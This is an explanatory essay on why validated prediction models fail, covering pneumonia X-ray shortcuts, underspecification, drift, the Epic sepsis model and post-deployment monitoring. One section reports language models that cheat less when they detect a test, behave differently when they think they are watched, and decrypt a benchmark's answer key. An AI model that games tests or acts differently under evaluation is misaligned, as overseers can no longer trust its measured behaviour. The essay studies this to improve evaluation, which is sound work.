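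In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital department had taken an X-ray. It was right about all 449 test images from the emergency department. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.67% on its error rate for such images. The paper's own interval extends to 0.82% because it allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, instead of 5% at one end.

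The calculation fails if the cases are not independent. One of the collections that Zech and colleagues used has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, or about 3.6 per patient. If a network tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, 3,000 images count as only about 820 independent cases, and the bound rises to nearly 0.4%.

### A small group with many errors

A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a small group. Suppose a system errs in 1% of all cases, but in 20% of cases from a group that makes up 2% of the population. In a test of 1,000 cases, it would get about four of the group's 20 cases wrong and about six of the other 980. The developer would accurately report ten errors in 1,000 cases, but that total wouldn't show the group's higher error rate.

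Breaking the results down by group might expose the problem, but 20 cases may be too few to show it. There is a 7% chance that the system would make at most one error among them, which would make the group look unremarkable. Even if the system got all 20 right, the upper bound on its error rate for the group would be about 14%. To lower that bound to 1%, the developer needs about 300 members of the group. A random sample would need some 15,000 people to include that many, so looking for members of the group deliberately takes much less work.

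The developer can do this only after deciding which group to look for. If a file has 20 yes-or-no entries, pairs of entries alone define 760 groups, such as people under 23 with a pending charge. If the developer tested every group at the 5% significance level, about 38 would look worse by chance even if the system were equally accurate for everyone. The developer can use a broad search like this to find possible problems, but then has to check them on fresh cases.

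### A model that reads the scanner tag

A larger test does not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works in the test cases. Suppose a hospital has a portable scanner that prints a tag on its images, and staff mostly use it for patients too ill to move. The tag appears on 90% of images of sick patients and 10% of images of healthy ones. A model predicts disease whenever the tag is present, whatever the lungs look like. The table shows how it would do on 1,000 patients, half of them sick, at this hospital and at another where staff use the portable scanner for 30% of patients regardless of their health.

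| | Sick, correct | Healthy, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag follows the disease | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 90% |
| Tag unrelated to the disease | 150 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 50% |

The second result is no better than tossing a coin. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, it would be 50% no matter how often staff used the scanner. Testing 100,000 more patients at the first hospital would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

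The 90% figure accurately measures the model's performance at the first hospital, as long as staff keep using the scanner in the same way. But the model is of little use even there, because its output only reflects the doctors' decisions about which patients to send to the portable scanner. It also misses every sick patient whose image has no tag, and these may be the patients whose illness the doctors had not recognised.

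### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays. The networks had about seven million weights and are old and small by current standards. The X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers measured each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

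A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two places. On X-rays from Indiana it scored 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). When the researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the first test and 77% in Indiana.

The combined test made the network look better than it was. On the held-back Mount Sinai images alone it scored 0.805, and on the NIH images alone 0.733, so it did about as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals that supplied its training images. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 92% of the positive images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH. A rule that ignores the picture and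 ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, and it scored 0.861.

A network can easily learn to apply this rule. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

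To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. They trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
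|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced set did worst on the internal test and best in Indiana. A developer who chose among the five by internal test score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise. This may be why networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear drop in performance there, although they did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Differences in labelling may also explain some of the difference between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

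Later studies found similar gaps. DeGrave's COVID-19 networks also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* tested four standard networks on a public collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou, then repeated the experiment with data from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan data. The Hainan hospital used pathogen tests to settle each diagnosis, so some of the drop may come from differences in labelling.

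### Equal scores, different models

Anyone who trained a network on the scanner-tag hospital's images would probably get one that reads the tag. In other cases, the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back cases. The developer then can't use the test to choose between them, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

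One of their examples is a standard formula for forecasting epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the growth rate is again 0.2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. More early case counts would not settle which is right. Somebody has to measure how long patients stay infectious.

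The random weights a deep network starts with can determine which version of the network the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would be more accurate on damaged ones.

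The researchers also trained ten networks, differing only in some of their starting weights, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a closer comparison of two of the networks, their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but clearly not equally well on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type could not have chosen between them from the standard results.

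A test result therefore applies to one trained version of a model. Even if the developer retrains the model on the same data and gets the same score, the new version may handle images from the fifth camera differently, so the clinic has to repeat the test on that camera.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the standard test does not cover. An evaluator can compare results between groups, test cases from a different source, such as a new camera, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Someone has to choose which group, source or detail to test.

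Disagreement between retrained versions can give a warning even when nobody has made that choice. On average, a pair of the 50 classifiers disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test photographs, and on 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in less usual settings. An evaluator can count disagreements without knowing the right answers, and they indicate where the training data did not determine the answer. But counting them will not catch a shortcut that all the versions share. Fifty networks from the scanner-tag hospital might all rely on the tag and agree almost perfectly.

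### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in real use. This is true of a scorecard, and of a network that has no information about why it is receiving an X-ray. But a large language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking scenario. This is called evaluation awareness. If it changes the model's behaviour, the measured error rate applies only to situations that the model takes for tests, and the rate in real use may be different.

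In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated far less often when it was told it was being tested. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the model in a situation where it could cheat on its task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line added at the start said that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. An evaluator who had run only the test with that line would have estimated a cheating rate about a fifth of the rate without it. The line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

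Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects its models. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of the safeguards against misuse. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method and results. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do.

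| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures depend on tools that can produce wrong readings of a model, as the natural language autoencoders described earlier sometimes do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

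The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. A model might look safer than it is because it suspects that someone is watching and holds back from a harmful action, or more dangerous than it is because it thinks nobody real will suffer and goes ahead. Both cases would count toward the 43%, so a reader cannot use the figure to correct the audit's other results.

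Researchers have found that recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested made it take fewer covert actions. The essay contrasts this with 2026 work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that Gemini models took more unethical actions when they read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking challenge. A similar mistake may have contributed to Claude Mythos 5's attack during the AISI test, although correcting it late did not help.

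How a model interprets a test's purpose may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

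This may explain why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line stated that the model's behaviour was being measured, which came close to revealing the test's purpose. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and nobody has yet tried both kinds of wording on Fable 5.2.

Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of ability. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is no evidence that the model can find obscure information without an answer key.

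### When testers need a hypothesis

More or better-chosen test cases close some of these gaps, even if nobody understands the model. A larger sample lowers the upper bound on the error rate, and extra cases from a known group give a usable figure for that group. Zech's team discovered that the combined score was misleading by scoring each hospital separately, without needing to know about metal tokens. Tests at several new hospitals can likewise reveal that a model depends on something local before anyone knows what it is.

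External validation does not catch a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as showing the condition also show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapsed lung. The network might then pass external validation wherever doctors use the same treatment, but miss newly arrived emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Someone would have to suspect that the network relies on tubes and test it on X-rays taken before treatment to find the fault.

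That suspicion is a hypothesis about how the model works, but a radiologist can form it without ever having looked inside a network. Other hypotheses come from the data. When Zech's network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error, the researchers did not at first know how. They looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Patients on the wards also had pneumonia more often (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia network could have used the differences between the images. Heat maps and other interpretability methods are most useful when neither expert knowledge nor a look through the data suggests what to test.

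One way to study evaluation awareness is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This measures the gap without requiring a theory of its cause, but it works only for decisions that come up often enough in real use to count. Evaluators can't responsibly wait for a series of real attacks to find out whether a model's good test results were genuine. For such rare events, they have to guess how the model classifies the test, then change that classification and see whether its behaviour changes. They can do this by rewording the scenario or, if they have the weights, by looking for a direction in the activations that represents being tested and suppressing it. If the model then behaves worse, its good results depended at least partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, they may have suppressed the wrong direction.

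## Why can a system that passed validation fail later or elsewhere?

Even a good test result with none of the faults described in the last section applies only to cases like those in the test. A hospital that tests a system may then use it on next year's patients, and other hospitals may buy it because of the same result. Drift is a change after validation in the cases a system receives, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Moving a system to a new hospital or county can immediately have the same effect as years of drift.

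### Three kinds of drift

A validated system can fail because the mix of cases changes. Suppose the police stop arresting people for minor offences. The defendants who still reach the pretrial office mostly have long records, so they are more alike, and the network will probably rank them less accurately than the old mix. Differences in the mix between places have the same effect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. All of them ranked patients more accurately at specialist cancer centres (AUC 0.90 to 0.95) than at other centres (0.85 to 0.93).

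The outcome can also become rarer or more common. At American veterans' hospitals, the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury during their stay fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. Models built on the 2003 data, both simple regressions and neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk. They still ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but their calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, had drifted. The patients had also become older and more often had diabetes or cancer, so several kinds of drift can happen together.

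Finally, an input can keep its name but change its meaning. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because the hospital has bought new instruments. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the share of ovarian-tumour patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on which clinician had examined them. Clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, so a recorded "no" was more reliable from some than from others. A model trained on careless measurements may also do worse when measurement improves.

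### The same model with fewer true alarms

A change in how common a condition is can make a model's alarms much less reliable, even if the model handles sick and healthy people exactly as before. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90% of those who don't. If p is the share of people who have the condition, the share of alarms that are true is

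0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 people in two places.

| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 16% |
| People with the condition it misses | 10 | 2 |

The model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 people in each place, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in either. But half the patients it flags are sick where the condition is more common, while a doctor in the other place has to check more than six flagged patients to find one who is sick. If the condition is rarer there because patients are generally healthier, the remaining cases may also be milder and harder to detect, which would lower the model's sensitivity.

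### Changes that people make

Staff can cause the same trouble by changing the model's inputs or how its output is used, even if the network's weights stay the same. After a software update, a hospital's record system might send blood results in different units or an hour later. A pretrial office might lower its threshold for detention from 40% to 30%, which would flag more people who would not have been rearrested.

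New uses are easy to overlook because nothing technical has changed. Suppose a court validates a score for deciding who should get text reminders about hearings, and judges then start to consult it when they set bail. The score may still predict missed hearings just as well, but the court never tested whether it predicts violence. A false positive, which used to result in an unnecessary text message, might now keep someone in jail for a week.

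Decisions based on a model also change the data its developers collect later. If doctors treat flagged patients early, many of those patients will recover. In the new records, the signs that used to precede serious illness will often precede recovery. A network retrained on those records could learn that patients with these signs are at low risk, and doctors who relied on it would stop treating them early.

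### Language models that change under the same name

Customers of a hosted language model may not know when it changes, because it runs on the provider's computers. The provider can train it further, store its weights less precisely to save money, or edit its standing instructions, all without changing the product's name. The OpenAI update that made the model flatter ChatGPT users, described earlier, kept the name GPT-4o.

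To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). An endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages from neighbouring 24-hour periods and counted only jumps far outside the usual variation.

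The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about 0.9 changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints. All but three changes affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details.

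The method is very sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or show whether the answers got better or worse. A hospital that detects such a jump therefore knows only that its old test results may no longer apply. The method also works only where the provider discloses probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace.

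### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a widely used medical model involved a regression, not a deep network. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of medical-records software, sold a model that scored patients every 15 minutes for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, and Epic kept its details secret.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the patients with sepsis whom it did flag, only 183 (7% of all sepsis cases) had not received antibiotics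 in time. About 12% of the alerts were true, so doctors would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from a health-policy institute at the same university, much of the gap came from differing definitions. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and discarded alerts that came after clinicians had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The model had therefore not necessarily got worse since Epic's test, which measured something less useful.

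The model's performance also varied with the mix of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Another IHPI article, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

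Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each trained it locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

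| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, but a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in Michigan. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

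By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that recent criticism draws mostly on studies of first-generation models, and that the company's guidance to customers supports local validation.

### Is a model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A successful external validation therefore shows only that the model worked in one setting at one time. Even good results in tens of varied places would not guarantee that the model would work in the next one, and nobody knows how patients will change.

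Their evidence includes a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which other researchers had tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. The expected range for a new group was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a new hospital could not know whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few.

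Taken strictly, the conclusion is true of any prediction about new cases, including a doctor's. It matters in practice when performance varies widely, as it did for the COVID-19 model. Performance varied much less in the ovarian cancer study, and a new hospital could reasonably have expected the model to rank patients well. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation, in many places, followed by a local test before each hospital starts using a model and by monitoring afterwards.

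The argument also applies to models that people can read. EuroSCORE, a published formula for estimating the risk of death in heart surgery, increasingly overestimated deaths in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did. Surgeons may have become willing to operate on patients with higher scores because anaesthesia and care had improved.

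### How many hospitals check again

In a survey of US hospitals published by ASTP (2025), a technology-policy office in the federal health department, 71% said they had used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after putting them into use, and 58% reported doing so for all or most of them. Only about half of the hospitals responded. ASTP also did not report how often hospitals checked their models or what they measured, so a hospital that checked once, a month after launch, could have answered yes.

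Other sources suggest that monitoring is less common. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review for clinicians, states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, though it gives no figure. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of medical AI products authorised by the FDA, the American device regulator, came with plans for surveillance after release. These sources may not contradict the survey, since a hospital can monitor a product even if its maker has no plan to.

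In November 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI was still seeking hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also urged buyers to decide in advance how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

Comparable figures for courts are hard to find. San Francisco's check of 22 pretrial assessments, mentioned earlier, covered the accuracy of the forms but not whether the scores still predict rearrest.

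### How monitoring works

To monitor a system, users record each input and output, add the true outcome when they learn it, and compare the results with those from validation. They also need a rule for when to act. In an example from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, a hospital reviews a model every quarter and revalidates it if the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72.

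The choice of measure matters because a model can keep a high AUC even if every predicted risk is far too high. EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 while its predictions rose to almost three times the actual death rate, so an AUC limit of 0.72 would never have been triggered. The example in *SMART* includes a quarterly calibration check but sets no calibration threshold that would require revalidation.

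A drop in performance is also hard to detect when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients a month, 20 of them have the condition, and staff investigate whenever the model catches 16 or fewer (80%). If the model's sensitivity is still 90%, there is a 13% chance of a false alarm each month. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, there is a 41% chance that staff will not investigate that month. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. This hospital would need five to ten months to collect them.

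### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Courts have to wait much longer. If a score predicts rearrest within two years, nobody can fully check scores issued in December 2026 until December 2028. Official statistics can take longer still. In September 2026, the newest Dutch national measurement of reoffending covered 2012 to 2022, according to a government letter (1848.nl, *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor*, 2026).

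Inputs are available immediately, so changes in them can serve as an early warning. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems with unchanged settings in a large healthcare organisation. All four came to perform differently than they had in validation. Missing and late inputs gave early signs of trouble, while monitoring based on outcomes lagged. Four systems in one organisation can't show how common this is. Inputs can also change harmlessly, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* points out, so an unusual month of data does not prove that a model is making more mistakes.

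Some outcomes can't be observed because the court's decision prevents them. In the earlier test set of 1,000 released defendants, 100 of the model's 240 flags were wrong. If judges had detained all 240, nobody would have learned which 100 were false positives, because none of the 240 could have reoffended outside jail. The court would have seen only the 60 rearrests among the 760 people it released. Judges who release some flagged defendants provide some of the missing evidence, but they probably release those who look safest.

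Automation can also remove the checks that reveal errors. Hospitals often find errors in X-ray reports when a second radiologist disagrees with the first. If AI reports normal X-rays by itself, these comparisons stop. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

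A successful model can seem to be failing because doctors act on its alarms. If 100 of 1,000 patients would become ill without treatment, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 90 of them, along with 90 patients who would stay well. If doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment prevents two-thirds of the illness, only 30 of the 90 become ill, plus the 10 whom the model missed. Its sensitivity now appears to be 30 out of 40, or 75%, and only 17% of its alarms appear true. A hospital that relied on these figures alone might switch off the model, even though treating the patients it flagged had prevented 60 illnesses.

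In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect and considered several remedies. A hospital could hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients, which would give a fair measurement but might deny those patients useful care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much illness the treatment prevented and adding it back. Their correction worked in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test the assumptions behind that estimate.

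Doctors' reactions can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 test of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to count as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would have counted as a correct negative.

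### An alarm without a cause

Suppose a hospital's monitoring shows that the share of alarms that are true has dropped from 50% to about 16%. At least three different events could explain the drop.

| What happened | Alarms per 1,000 patients | Apparently true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition became rarer (10% to 2%) | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| A new scanner lowered specificity from 90% to 50% | 540 | 90 | 17% |
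| Doctors prevented two-thirds of the illness in flagged patients | 180 | 30 | 17% |

Each cause calls for a different response. If the condition has become rarer, the hospital may want to recalibrate the model or raise its threshold. If the scanner is responsible, the hospital should correct the images or retrain the model. If treatment is working, it should leave the model alone, since lowering the scores would remove alarms for the people the treatment protects. Misidentifying the cause can make the model worse. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which mistaking a change in the mix of cases for a change in the outcome's frequency led to a recalibration that worsened the predictions.

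In this example, investigators can tell the three events apart by the number of alarms, without examining the model. Real cases are harder because the hospital may have replaced a scanner, changed a treatment and admitted sicker patients in the same quarter. A dated record of every such change gives investigators a list of possible causes, and they can test some of these by rerunning stored cases. For a hosted language model, the record will omit any model changes the provider didn't announce.

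## Can continued validation take the place of understanding?

A hospital could retest its model every quarter and investigate every alarm without understanding how the model works. Some philosophers and lawyers think this would be good enough, since people already rely on many things they do not understand. Others reply that past success is too weak a reason to trust a result that could deprive someone of their liberty or life.

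### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though researchers are still unsure how it works. In both cases, doctors relied on evidence that patients got better.

Plausible theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people developed cancer than in the comparison group.

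Defenders of black boxes conclude that a hospital should choose whichever model does best in careful tests, because choosing a less accurate one that doctors can understand would lead to avoidable misdiagnoses. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer them even to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to value interpretability. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. If a black box is right 95% of the time but doctors follow its advice for only half of their patients, they will be right about 90% of the time. With an interpretable model that is right 92% of the time and whose advice they always follow, they would be right 92% of the time. This argument depends on how doctors behave, and experience with an accurate black box might lead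 them to trust it.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. The aspirin molecule is the same today as it was a century ago, whereas a developer may retrain a model every few months. Developers can address this by freezing the weights and repeating the tests after every update. Drugs can also lose their effect, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. But drugs act on human biology, which is much the same in every hospital, while models rely on images and records that each hospital produces differently.

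A more serious difference is that a drug trial tests whether the treatment causes an improvement. Researchers give the drug to a random half of the patients, so a large difference between the halves is probably due to the drug. Ordinary validation of a model only measures how well its predictions match what happened. For example, one neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate low.

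Suppose 4% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it, while 8% of other patients die under ordinary care. The network correctly ranks the asthma patients as lower risk, and it would pass a test on past records. If a hospital then used it to decide which patients to send home, the death rate among asthma patients would rise toward 15%.

Defenders of validation can reasonably reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the hospital would be at fault for using it to answer a different question. Researchers can test whether using a model helps patients, without looking inside it, by running a trial in which only some doctors, chosen at random, see its output. But in this case researchers would discover the problem through extra deaths among asthma patients, whereas a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the risk score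 might have objected before the trial began.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the case for relying on validation a philosophical basis. They write about computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow if it made one today, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing a reliable simulation's result even if they can't follow how the simulation reached it. They call this view computational reliabilism, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general.

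On Goldman's theory, the believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect researchers to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Some of these are less helpful for a deep network than for a simulation.

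Verification means checking that a program correctly implements the mathematical model behind it. A simulation often implements an established scientific theory, so programmers can check the program against that theory. Engineers of a deep network can verify that their software does the arithmetic correctly, but they have no prior theory of rearrest or pneumonia to check the weights against.

Robustness analysis also provides weaker support for deep networks. Researchers first check whether several different models predict the same result, then look for the shared structure that produces it. The first step works on black boxes, but the models may agree only because they share a shortcut, like the networks that all relied on the scanner tag. The second step requires looking inside the models. Most of the support for a deep network therefore has to come from validation and a good track record.

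A track record helps only if the next case is similar to the earlier ones, and someone has to judge which differences matter. The owner of an espresso machine knows that new beans might affect the coffee and that repainting the kitchen won't. A hospital that buys a new scanner may not know whether its neural network depends on some detail of the old images. It can retest the network, but it has to either recognise which changes might matter or retest after every change. This seems to me the main weakness of the reliabilist case, though it is a practical one that frequent testing can reduce.

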